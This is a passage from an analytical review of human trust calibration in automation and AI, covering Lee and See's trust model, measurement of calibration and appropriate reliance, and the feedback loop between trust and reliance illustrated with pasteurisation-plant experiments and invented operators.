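A correlation would also hide the fact that Martin's trust ratings rise far too little as the program's capability increases. The correlation is 0.998, almost the highest possible value, because the ratings rise steadily. Lee and See define resolution as how precisely trust differentiates levels of capability, and "precisely" could refer to either the size of the response or its consistency. Their diagram compares the widths of two ranges, which is closer to a slope than to a correlation.

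### Functional and temporal specificity

Martin's trust has some functional specificity because he rates each mode separately. If he thought only of "the program" and gave every mode 75, his slope across the modes would be 0. But resolution and functional specificity are different properties. Martin might have no opinion about individual modes but judge very accurately which of five rival programs is best. He would then have good resolution between programs but no functional specificity.

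Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time, including changes caused by a new situation. Suppose a new clerk took over the parish register in 1843 and wrote so badly that the handwriting mode gets only 55 per cent of his pages right. Martin's rating of 75 suited the earlier pages but is now 20 points too high. If Martin's trust had high temporal specificity, it would fall when he reached 1843, preferably when he saw the handwriting rather than after fifty mistakes. The trust of the Royal Majesty's officers apparently had low temporal specificity, because they relied on the GPS receiver in the same way before and after it lost the satellite signal.

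Quick reactions can also be a mistake. If the program gets 75 per cent of pages right and its errors are independent, it will get at least three pages in a row wrong about a dozen times in a thousand pages. If he lowered his trust each time, he would be reacting to chance, since the program's capability hasn't changed. Temporal specificity, as Lee and See define it, requires trust to follow capability, but a user can see only the program's results.

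The evidence on functional specificity is mixed. In the pasteurisation experiments, distrust of a faulty controller did not spread to others. But *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 calibration studies by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), reports an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which one inaccurate system lowered people's trust in similar but independent systems and led them to verify more. In another experiment, by Holländer and colleagues, the failure of one subsystem reduced trust in the whole system. That loss of trust may be justified, because the whole may really be less capable when a part fails. Walliser's participants might also have been reasoning sensibly if they suspected that all the systems shared the same faulty design.

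Temporal specificity seems to be limited. One experiment in the survey found that people responded slowly to changes in reliability. They rated a system that had fallen from perfect to 80 per cent as less reliable than one that had been at 80 per cent throughout, and when a system improved, their ratings rose by less than its reliability did. Two people can therefore judge the same machine differently because of how reliable it used to be.

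Lee and See also cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's changed little. They suggest that people who are inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures when reliability was constant, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers, the reverse of what one would expect. Wischnewski and colleagues mention a later study in which people with high expectations of automation were more sensitive to changes in its reliability. If Lee and See's suggestion is right, a designer shouldn't assume that the most trusting users are the most likely to overtrust. Detecting failures is only indirect evidence about trust, though, because a person can notice every failure without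 changing her opinion of the machine.

### Whether trust and capability share a scale

The calculation for Martin assumes that a trust rating of 75 corresponds to a success rate of 75 per cent, but nothing in either measure justifies this. A success rate is a count of pages, with a natural zero and unit. A rating of 75 may show only that Martin trusts one mode more than another he rated 70. On a scale from 1 to 7, nobody could say which number he should choose for a program that succeeds three times in four. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that trust and capability lie on different underlying scales and so cannot be compared directly. If so, "trust equals capability" and the diagonal in the diagram may have no clear meaning.

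Researchers who compare trust with accuracy anyway have to choose how to convert one scale into the other, and that choice can change the result. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults to judge 15 predictions from an AI that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. The participants' trust afterwards averaged about 3.9 on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1, which made the average 0.73. Dividing by 5 would have given 0.78. The choice is harmless when comparing two groups of people, but for an AI with an accuracy of 0.75, the first conversion would show slight undertrust and the second slight overtrust.

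Capability can be just as hard to measure. Ventura and colleagues compared trust with six benchmarks, including accuracy, precision (the share of lesions flagged as melanoma that are melanoma) and recall (the share of melanomas that the AI flags). For example, an AI might examine 15 lesions, six of them melanomas, and flag four, of which three are melanomas. It has classified 11 of the 15 correctly, so its accuracy is 73 per cent. Its precision is 75 per cent, but it has missed half the melanomas, so its recall is only 50 per cent. A person who rates her trust at 73 is perfectly calibrated if the benchmark is accuracy, but overtrusts the AI by 23 points if it is recall. The definition of capability helps a little in choosing a benchmark, because it refers to the user's goals, and someone worried about a mole cares most about missed cancers.

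In the experiment, ratings made during the task came closest to the accuracy of the cases people had seen, and the questionnaire scores came closest to recall. Ventura and colleagues suspect that these matches are due to chance. That seems right, since comparing several measures of trust with six benchmarks is likely to produce a match.

Another of Ventura and colleagues' inferences, that participants picked up on differences in the quality of the AI's predictions, is less secure. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, some with better predictions than others. The set explained about 6 per cent of the variation in trust ratings during the task, but on average about 31 per cent of the variation in the distance between those ratings and the benchmarks. That distance would differ between sets even if nobody had noticed any difference in quality. Suppose everyone rates their trust at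 70, and the AI is right 60 per cent of the time in one set and 90 per cent in another. The first group's ratings are then 10 points too high and the second group's are 20 points too low, only because the benchmarks differ.

### Asking for an estimate

The simplest reply to the objection is to ask people to estimate the machine's reliability instead. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* defines overtrust as a mistaken belief, the overestimation of a machine's reliability. Martin could estimate how many of the next 100 damaged pages the program will transcribe correctly. If he says 70 and the true figure is 50, he is wrong by 20 pages, and no conversion is needed. Researchers can then study calibration and resolution separately. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) sets out to do this by examining how accurate people's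 estimates are and how sensitive those estimates are to actual reliability.

An estimate measures belief rather than trust, and the two can differ, as with Owen and Ruth. If Martin correctly expects the handwriting mode to get 75 out of 100 pages right but still feels uneasy about it, his estimate doesn't show whether his trust is too low.

People may not make this distinction in practice. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate each prediction for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, and the three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93. These correlations may partly reflect the study's design, so they don't establish that little would be lost by asking only about accuracy. Participants gave all three ratings on similar sliders 15 times, which makes it tempting to put each slider in the same place. They were also looking at a stranger's skin lesion, so they had no reason to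 feel betrayed by a mistake.

### Following changes

A researcher can avoid comparing levels by checking whether trust moves in the right direction. If the program gets worse and Martin's trust rises, his trust has moved in the wrong direction, whatever the units. In the 2023 survey, the most common method was to check whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this can't reveal overtrust or undertrust, since people may rank two systems correctly and still think too highly of both. Martin would pass this test because he ranked the three modes in the right order.

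They consider correlations a better method. But Martin's correlation of 0.998 would make him look like an almost ideal user. A correlation stays the same if someone adds 20 points to every rating or halves all of them. Correlations therefore avoid the objection about scales, but for the same reason they can't show how much a person overtrusts.

The slope is a better measure because it reflects the size of the response, but it reintroduces the problem of units. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) use "trust sensitivity" to mean how much trust changes as actual reliability changes. (This is Deborah Lee, not the co-author of the 2004 model.) They acknowledge that a very sensitive user may be overreacting. Identifying an overreaction requires knowing how much trust should have changed, which again requires a common unit.

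The objection is therefore a bigger problem for calibration than for resolution or specificity. A researcher can check whether Martin ranks the modes correctly, or whether a fault in one mode lowers his trust in another, without deciding what a trust rating of 75 means.

### Measuring behaviour

When researchers measure trust through behaviour, they can sometimes work out how much reliance on automation is correct. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, described in the 2023 survey, people looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could calculate the best number of images to delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. The actual and ideal amounts can be compared directly because both are numbers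 of images. Eighteen of the 96 papers used a broadly similar behavioural measure.

But trust and dependence correlate weakly, so delegating too much is poor evidence of overtrust. Wischnewski and colleagues note that a person may over-delegate just to reduce her workload. The method also works only where users can choose how much to delegate and the experimenter knows how much is lost with each mistake, which is rare outside a game.

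Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, proposed a game that would measure trust, reliance and capability on scales with a true zero. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and decide what share to give to a robot, which can sort 20, 50 or 80 per cent of pieces in time. The belt runs at a speed that lets each player sort 80 per cent of the pieces alone. The paper reports no results.

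Even on a shared scale, the numbers would not be comparable in the way calibration requires, because the right amount of reliance depends on what the person can do as well as on the machine. If a player never misses a piece while her load is within her ability, and the robot sorts the stated percentage of whatever it receives, she does best by keeping 80 pieces in every 100 and giving the robot 20, whichever of the three capabilities it has. If the robot's capability were 80 per cent and she matched her reliance to it, she would give it 80 pieces, of which it would sort 64. With her own 20, that makes 84, whereas keeping 80 would give 96.

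*Trust in automated vehicles* argues instead that calibration is in practice an assessment, not an objective measurement. In its example, a driver gets ready to take over when she expects the car to ask her to, and an observer could reasonably call her trust well calibrated without any numbers. Accident investigators work this way, and it is often good enough, but someone other than the user has to make the assessment. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had no data on how well the systems performed, so it asked users whether their trust matched the system's performance. People who overtrust a system will generally think their trust is justified, so their answers can't reveal the overtrust.

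### Do well-calibrated users perform better?

Good calibration is worth pursuing only if it helps people perform a task. Merritt and colleagues tested whether it does with 155 students who screened X-ray images with the help of an automated screener. They measured calibration in three ways: how accurately students perceived the screener's reliability at a single point in time, how much that perception changed as the actual reliability changed, and how much students' trust changed as the actual reliability changed.

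Only the first of the three measures was significantly related to both how well students did the task and how often they noticed the screener's failures. Together, the measures accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in performance and 4 per cent of the variation in detecting failures. Trust sensitivity, the only one based on trust itself, had no detectable relationship with either. This is a disappointing result for a concept that researchers treat as central to safe automation. However, it comes from one laboratory task, and trust sensitivity may do badly partly because it counts overreaction as good calibration.

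Trust can affect performance when a machine is better than its user. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with advice from a simulated recognition system that was right 95 per cent of the time. The more they trusted the system relative to their confidence in themselves, the more the advice improved their accuracy (a correlation of 0.32). But even those who trusted it did worse than the system would have done alone. The task shows that undertrust can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't test calibration, since someone who trusted the system blindly would have scored 95 per cent.

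The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues covers how well calibrated people are to begin with, and finds that they usually trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. Some studies also found that people overtrusted unreliable systems and undertrusted reliable ones, which is Martin's pattern. Part of this could come from the questionnaires, because people who avoid the ends of a rating scale will rate reliable and unreliable systems closer together than they actually judge them to be. The survey's 96 papers all reported laboratory or online experiments, with no field studies, so it can't show whether people who use a machine every day for years become better calibrated.

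A short experiment probably doesn't give people enough time to calibrate their trust. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over 15 cases, but they couldn't reliably fit their statistical models of calibration over time, so they didn't really test the question. Telling people about the AI's limitations affected some of their ratings, but much less than the cases they happened to see did.

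Judging when to trust a language model is particularly difficult because one model answers questions on almost any subject in the same fluent style. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's answers and explanations and judge how likely each answer was to be correct. This puts the person's confidence and the model's accuracy on the same scale, so the study largely avoids the objection about units, although it measures belief more directly than trust.

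Steyvers and colleagues describe two gaps between people and a language model. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap, which is closely related to resolution, is the difference between how well people and the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. With the model's default explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's internal confidence.

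The calibration gap compares a reader's confidence with the model's confidence, which can differ from the model's accuracy. If a model is 90 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time, a reader who shares its confidence has no calibration gap but is still overconfident by 20 points. Readers' overestimate of accuracy is more direct evidence of miscalibration. The size of that overestimate is specific to the models in the experiments, which newer ones have overtaken, and a reader with the same confidence in a more accurate model would be closer to the truth. The effect of length is more troubling, because readers' confidence varied with the length of the answer even though length carried no information about whether the answer was right.

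### Trusting the program and accepting a page

Martin's trust in the handwriting mode as a whole is perfectly calibrated, but he has to decide page by page, and his trust doesn't help him identify which 25 pages in every 100 contain a mistake. If he accepts all 100, he accepts 25 bad pages. If he matches his trust by accepting 75 pages at random, he can expect to accept about 19 bad pages and reject about 19 good ones, making about 38 wrong decisions instead of 25.

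Researchers who study AI advice call getting these individual decisions right "appropriate reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. They draw on Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the distinction. Ten of the experiments took what they call the traditional view, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Another ten used Schemmer's measures, which also account for what the person would have decided alone.

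A numerical example shows most easily why this matters. Suppose Martin reads 100 dates in the register himself, then sees the program's reading of each and makes a final choice.

| Martin's first reading | Program's reading | Number of dates | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | Right in all 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the program's reading in 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Keeps his own reading in 6 |
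| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong in all 10 |

Martin ends up with the right date in 71 of the 75 cases where the program was right, or 95 per cent. He already had the right answer in 55 of them, so his agreement there does not show whether he can recognize good advice. Schemmer's measures therefore leave out the cases where the two readings agree. Relative AI reliance is the share of his own mistakes that Martin corrects when the program is right, 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. Relative self-reliance is the share of his correct readings that he keeps when the program is wrong, 6 out of 15, or 40 per cent. Martin is thus much better at accepting correct advice than at resisting wrong advice, which cannot be seen from his final accuracy of 77 per cent, slightly better than the program's 75 and his own initial 70.

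Martin could have the same scores with very different levels of trust. If he estimated that the program gets 75 dates right in 100, he would be perfectly calibrated and would still give up nine correct readings for wrong ones. A colleague who thought the program was right only half the time would be badly calibrated, but she might make better choices than Martin if she could spot the smudged figures it misreads. Raees and Papangelis go further, arguing that ratings of trust don't show whether reliance is appropriate. This is too strong if it means trust has no influence, but it is correct as a warning about measurement, because a person can express high trust in a system that usually agrees with her for that reason alone.

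If Martin had a separate, accurate level of trust in each date, close to 100 for right readings and close to 0 for wrong ones, he would nearly always choose correctly. Appropriate reliance in Schemmer's sense is thus an extreme case of Lee and See's specificity and resolution. Whether anyone can reach it depends on the clues available. A smudge on the page is a clue, but when a clean page is transcribed confidently with one wrong digit, there may be no clue to the error.

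This shows a weakness in measures of appropriate reliance, which score each choice by its outcome. Suppose Martin takes five minutes to check a page, loses an hour later if he misses a mistake, and can't tell good pages from bad. If each page has a 25 per cent chance of a mistake, he loses 15 minutes on average by accepting one unchecked, so he should check them all. A measure that treated each check as a rejection would count the checks on the 75 good pages as under-reliance, although he made the best decision he could with what he knew.

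Researchers do not agree on what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe a view, concerned with the dominance of technology over its users, in which a person who changes a wrong answer to match correct advice shows "beneficial over-reliance". The traditional view counts the same behaviour as appropriate reliance. Anyone comparing two experiments on over-reliance needs to check which behaviours the researchers counted in each.

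Most of the evidence also comes from people with little at stake. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Nearly all had people give their own answer before they saw the advice, which Schemmer's measures require. Outside the laboratory, people often turn to a machine because they don't want to work out the answer first, and without that first answer nobody can tell which mistakes the machine corrected and which it caused. The tasks mostly had one right answer that a person could accept or reject. Helen's question about subletting might be like that, but if she asks the assistant to draft a letter to her landlord, she may keep two paragraphs, rewrite the third and delete a good sentence. Raees and Papangelis note that measures for this kind of partial reliance hardly exist yet.

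## The feedback loop between trust and reliance

A person's trust in a machine can be much higher or lower than its capability justifies, and can stay that way for years. Lee and See explain this with a feedback loop in which trust affects whether people rely on automation, and reliance affects what they learn about it. The loop can correct a mistaken opinion or keep a person from ever discovering the mistake.

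### Once round the loop

Suppose Owen and Ruth's pasteurisation plant installs a new pump controller. Owen watches it handle a small surge, and the display shows the tank level holding steady. From this information he comes to believe that the controller can cope with surges, and he begins to trust it. Before the next surge, he forms an intention to use the controller, based on his trust and on how well he could run the pump by hand, how busy he is, how bad an overflow would be and how much effort the settings take. He may still fail to act on that intention because he runs out of time or enters a setting wrongly. If the controller takes over, he sees it deal with another surge and has new information to judge it by.

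People sometimes rely on automation for reasons other than trust. Lee and See mention operators who knowingly accept worse output for a while to learn how a system behaves. Factors unrelated to the operator, such as the weather or poor maintenance, can also change the controller's capability.

If Ruth distrusts the controller and works the pump by hand, she doesn't see how the controller performs, so she gets no evidence that could change her mind. An operator who trusts it completely has that evidence on the screen but may not look at it, since people monitor trusted automation less. Occasional faults then go unnoticed and trust keeps growing. Disuse and misuse can therefore both sustain themselves.

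### When the machine is switched off

How much Ruth can learn about the pump controller without using it depends on the kind of automation. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished automation that acquires information, analyses it, selects a decision or carries out an action. Gao and Lee (2006) point out in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that an air traffic controller can see how well a radar works even when she doesn't accept what it shows. People can learn what a photocopier's automatic sorter can do only by using it, and the same is true of a pump controller.

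Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment after the automation became more reliable. They write that people usually have to rely on automation for their trust in it to grow. But Ruth's trust could still grow if she watched the controller during Owen's shift, heard good reports of it from colleagues, or had to use it because the manual control had broken again.

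### A difference of 0.04

A simple example shows how much the loop can magnify a small difference in initial trust. Trust, self-confidence and capability are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The new controller's capability is 0.9, and both operators have a self-confidence of 0.5. They use the controller only when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and each use closes 20 per cent of the gap between their trust and 0.9. Owen's trust starts at 0.52 and Ruth's at 0.48.

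| Surges so far | Owen's trust | Ruth's trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.596 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.657 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 0.859 | 0.480 |

A questionnaire on the first morning would hardly have detected the gap of 0.04 between the two operators. After ten surges the gap has grown to 0.38, although the controller is the same and both operators follow the same rule.

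An early failure can have the same effect as a low starting point. Suppose a failed use cuts trust by 20 per cent. If the controller fails on Owen's first use, his trust drops to 0.416 and he never tries it again. If it fails after ten good uses, his trust drops to 0.687, but he keeps using it and his trust recovers.

Self-confidence matters as much as trust. If Ruth has a bad shift working by hand and her self-confidence slips to 0.45, she switches to the controller, and one good use raises her trust to 0.564. She keeps using it when her self-confidence returns to 0.5, so a temporary drop in self-confidence has permanently changed how she runs the pump.

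The example exaggerates by leaving out the day-to-day variation in real people's trust. If Ruth's trust varied by even 0.03, it would eventually exceed 0.5, and one good use might be enough to convince her. With that much variation, the loop predicts a long delay more than a permanent refusal.

### The pasteurisation experiments

Lee and Moray's evidence for the loop comes from a simulated orange-juice plant. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. During a fault, the plant missed the setting the operator had asked for by an amount that varied randomly around an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent.

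Lee and Moray first predicted trust from the current trial's performance and fault alone. That ignored everything the operator remembered, so they added the previous trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the resulting equation with its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it is:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

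T is trust, P is the plant's performance from 0 to 100, F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4, and t is the trial number. The first term carries 57 per cent of the previous trial's trust into the current one. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding still earlier trials did not improve the fit.

The equation shows what a fault does over time. Holding performance constant, the largest fault changes trust by these amounts:

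| Trial | Fault lasts one trial | Fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.96 | −2.96 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −3.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | −3.75 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −3.91 |

Most of the loss of trust after a fault comes at once, and the rest is spread over several trials. If the fault continues, the loss approaches 4.13 points. Researchers call this lag the inertia of trust. Lee and See describe it as an exponential response with a time constant, which corresponds to temporal specificity because it sets how quickly trust follows capability. A coefficient of 0.570 gives a time constant of about 1.8 trials, the time a leftover effect takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its size. Lee told Raeth and Reising that the intervals were six minutes long, so the time constant is roughly 11 minutes.

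Inertia is fairly weak in this equation, since five-sixths of the trust lost in a single bad trial returns by the next trial. The equation also predicts that trust eventually returns to its old level once a fault is gone, but Lee and Moray found that it did not fully recover, so something else must have held it down. Operators who had switched to manual control may have seen too little of the repaired automation to fully regain their trust, as the loop would suggest, but the equation has no term for whether the operator was using the automation.

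Chronic faults raise a similar difficulty. Lee and See report that trust falls during such a fault until operators understand it and learn to work around it. The equation can represent this only through performance. If operators learn to compensate and raise the plant's performance by 10 points, their trust ends up about 1.1 points higher. The equation can't represent an operator who trusts the machine more because she now understands the fault.

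Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nothing in the model explains why trust should be a weighted sum, and that the model may apply only to the experiment that produced it. The coefficients give this objection some support, because with no faults and a performance of 100, trust in the equation settles at 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. The equation is a good summary of how trust changed in one simulated plant, but its coefficients should not be treated as constants that apply to people in general.

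Raeth and Reising came close to doing so. They extended the equation to fighter pilots on a three-hour combat mission and predicted how experienced and inexperienced pilots would respond to failures. Their model took a step every 12 seconds. Lee pointed out to them that the steps in his work with Moray lasted six minutes. They also built in the difference between the two kinds of pilot by assuming that novices give more weight to recent events. The pilots were simulated, so the predictions remain untested.

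### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray's 1994 paper shifted the focus from operators' trust in automation to their use of it. In the equation that Raeth and Reising quote, an operator's use of automatic control depends on her use of it in the previous trial, the difference between her trust and her self-confidence, her personal bias towards automatic or manual control, and chance. An operator who has little trust in a controller may therefore still use it if she has even less confidence in herself.

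The figure of 60 to 86 per cent that Lee and See quote refers to this equation, although it appears in their review straight after the account of how faults affect trust. In Lee's 1992 dissertation, the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers, not in trust ratings.

It also does not show how much of reliance is due to trust. Operators tended to repeat what they had done before, so an equation that includes their previous use will predict well for that reason alone. Including their personal biases also improves the fit. A reader would need the percentage for the same equation without trust and self-confidence to isolate their contribution, but neither the dissertation's abstract nor the 2004 review gives it.

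The result is compatible with the weak correlation Patton found across people, because Lee and Moray followed the same operators from trial to trial and used a bias term to account for stable differences between operators.

Lee's dissertation also provides some evidence that the equation fits more than one set of data. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and operators' biases in the equation corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. In the last of four experiments, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted, and certain patterns of looking were associated with poor performance.

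Other studies that Lee and See review also suggest that self-confidence affects reliance. Drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in a navigation aid that made errors, and relied on it less, than drivers in an unfamiliar one. Students were more confident in themselves than pilots were and less willing to hand tasks over to automation, although the pilots' experience with automation might explain the difference.

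In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, the automation imitated each participant's past behaviour and performed exactly as well as the participant did. People still had more confidence in themselves, a preference that a difference in capability can't explain.

### Failures, early and late

Fox and Boehm-Davis found in 1998 that people trusted and relied on automation less when its reliability started low, even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then fell. Lee and See think the feedback loop may be responsible, because people stop using a system they distrust and so trust it even less. People might also give more weight to first impressions, which would produce the same result even in someone who watched the machine all day.

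People who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it when they discover that it isn't, according to Dzindolet and colleagues. Muir and Moray found that trust depended especially on a system's worst behaviour. But Victor Riley showed in 1994 that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, presumably because they can allow for it.

Some studies suggest that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below a certain level, but they disagree on whether that level is 90, 70 or 60 per cent. This range is too wide to help anyone decide whether a particular system is reliable enough. Lee and See conclude that no single figure exists, because the timing and consequences of failures also matter.

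The research on monitoring concerns people who trust automation too much. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people who had other tasks often missed the failures of highly reliable automation. In an earlier study, people whose only job was to monitor the automation caught nearly all its failures. Later experiments found the same problem among experienced pilots, and when failures were rare.

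A cycle of growing trust and shrinking vigilance could explain why operators miss automation failures. Moray proposed an explanation less critical of the operators, that people with several jobs sensibly look less often at a machine that seldom fails. Both explanations predict much the same missed failures, so researchers can't tell which is right by counting misses. They would have to work out how often each display should be checked and see whether operators checked it less than that.

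One remedy is to interrupt the automation. In a flight simulation, participants who monitored the engines themselves for 10 minutes detected later failures much better than participants who left the monitoring automated throughout. The break may have lowered their trust, but it may also have reminded them what a normal engine display looks like.

### Where people start

Lee and See place individual, organisational and cultural context around the loop. This context matters to the loop mainly because it affects how much people trust a machine at first, and that initial level of trust can last if it determines whether they try the machine at all.

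Some people are generally more inclined to trust than others. Psychologists expect this to matter most in ambiguous situations and to matter less as people gain experience. Ruth is an exception because she accumulates no experience. A trusting disposition also does not necessarily make people careless, since people who scored high on complacency in Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment were better at detecting failures.

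Organisations supply reputations and formal roles, which give people an opinion of a machine before they use it. To show the influence of culture, Lee and See cite a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents in which the Americans were more trusting of people in general. They also count groups of workers as cultures. Zuboff found that operators who had already worked with computers were more willing to trust and accept the new systems. Most of Lee and See's evidence for organisational and cultural influences comes from research on trust between people.

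### Gao and Lee's simulation

Two years after the review, Gao and Lee turned the loop into equations for a computer simulation. The simulated operator has beliefs about the automation's capability and her own. When she can observe the automation, her belief about it moves part of the way towards its true capability. Her trust then moves part of the way towards that belief, with some random variation, and her self-confidence follows her belief about herself in the same way. She switches to automatic control when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by a set margin, and back to manual when her self-confidence exceeds her trust by the same margin. If the difference is smaller than the margin, she stays in her current mode.

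They compared the model with data from 24 people who had run a version of the pasteurisation plant for Katrina See's 2002 thesis. Half heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise. Faults affected the automatic control on one day and the manual control on another, and grew larger over ten trials. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in how operators' reliance was distributed from trial to trial.

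Gao and Lee chose some of the settings by searching for a good fit, so the percentages are not predictions made in advance. Changing one setting at a time was more informative. In the condition where the model fitted best, at 79 per cent, removing the margin between switching on and off reduced the fit to 6 per cent. Without the margin, simulated operators switched back and forth constantly, while real operators spent nearly all of a trial in one mode. But removing trust's inertia, so that it followed belief immediately, reduced the fit only to 77 per cent.

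The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people are reluctant to switch and much weaker evidence that their trust lags behind their beliefs. That version of the model still had a lag in beliefs, which took time to catch up with capability. Removing that lag instead, and keeping the one in trust, gave a fit of 80 per cent, slightly better than the settings Gao and Lee preferred.

Gao and Lee's margin of 0.27 also changes the invented example, because trust of 0.52 or 0.48 would not make anyone with a self-confidence of 0.5 switch in either direction. Owen and Ruth would both stay in whichever mode the shift began in, so the plant's default setting would matter more than the small difference in their trust. Lee and See use the term hysteresis for a delayed response that depends on the direction of change, and such a margin is one way to produce it.

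Participants' ratings also followed the model reasonably well. Across conditions, the correlation between simulated and reported trust ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. For self-confidence it ranged from 0.47 to 0.86, and the lowest figure was largely due to one participant whose confidence collapsed when a fault began. In the condition with the best fit, people's self-confidence rose markedly when they took manual control during automation faults. This is direct evidence from people for part of the loop, because their choices affected what they learned about themselves.

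The experiment did not test the claim that distrusted automation can't regain trust. Every trial began in automatic mode, so operators always saw the automation operate, and Gao and Lee treated it as observable throughout. They compared observable and unobservable automation only in a simulation. After a fault ended, simulated operators returned to the automation sooner if they could see how it was performing while they worked by hand.

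Gao and Lee think observability may explain why trust recovered slowly in the 1992 pasteurisation study but people returned to repaired automation without delay in other studies. The simulation shows that observability could cause such a difference, but not that it did, because the studies also differed in other ways. A direct test would let people run a pump by hand after a fault, and show half of them what the controller would be doing. If the loop works as Lee and See describe, that half should return to the controller sooner.

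In Gao and Lee's model, lost trust can also return without new evidence, because the operator's belief drifts slowly towards her original opinion of the automation while it is out of sight. Someone who thought well of the controller, lost trust after a fault and switched to manual would gradually become willing to try it again, but someone like Ruth, who began with a low opinion, would not. The model therefore predicts that bad first impressions last longer than the effects of bad experiences. Gao and Lee did not test this prediction on people, since varying the rate of drift barely affected the fit.

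### Operators who grow apart

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that two people may report the same trust today even though one person's trust has risen and the other's has fallen. They may also respond differently to the next failure. The few studies of moment-to-moment change have found that trust usually rises after the automation succeeds and falls after it fails. It is still unclear from these studies whether people's trust changes in different patterns or differs only in how strongly it reacts.

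*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) suggests that people fall into distinct types according to how their trust changes. Participants completed a survey covering 28 dimensions of personality and attitude, and the researchers then recorded their trust during an experiment. Clustering these records produced three groups of people, labelled Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators. The groups differed in seven characteristics, including extraversion, neuroticism and how well people expected the automation to perform.

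This is evidence from people that trust follows different courses, but the three types are less certain. The clustering method, k-means, divides any data into as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if people differ only by degree. With 28 dimensions compared, one or two would also be likely to differ between the groups by chance at the usual significance threshold. The types would be more convincing if the survey could predict the course of new participants' trust.

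*Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI* proposes a different shape. In its simulation, good results and growing trust reinforce each other until limits on that growth produce a plateau. Owen's trust follows this pattern, climbing quickly and leveling off near 0.9. Many mechanisms would produce such a curve, so finding it in real users would only weakly support this one.

People also talk to each other about the machines they use. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee (2026) simulated team members who used automation, took turns and discussed it. Trust did not settle at similar levels, and small early disturbances led to different outcomes. According to Renata and Lee, researchers have generally assumed that trust within a team converges, but those researchers' studies have typically lasted hours or days and provide little evidence about a crew travelling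 to another planet. Renata and Lee report that their results are consistent with data from people, which gives the model some support, though many models might reproduce a general pattern of divergence.

The example of Owen and Ruth shows why the timing of a conversation might matter, using the original rule without Gao and Lee's margin. If they talk before the first surge and meet halfway, at 0.50, neither trusts the controller more than themselves. Neither uses it, and Owen loses a tool he would have come to value. If they talk after Owen has used it twice, Ruth needs to move only 20 per cent of the way towards his trust of 0.657. That takes her to about 0.515, and she switches the controller on at the next surge.

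## Trusting the process of a machine-learned system that cannot be inspected

Owen and Ruth could judge the pump controller without waiting for another surge by asking an engineer how it works. Helen can't judge her AI assistant this way. Its maker can tell her how engineers trained it, but nobody wrote the rules by which it concluded that her lease allows subletting, so nobody can show them to her.

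If process is one of the bases of trust, this is a problem for any large machine-learned model. As an argument, it runs:

1. To trust a machine's process, a person must be able to understand its algorithms and judge that they suit the situation.
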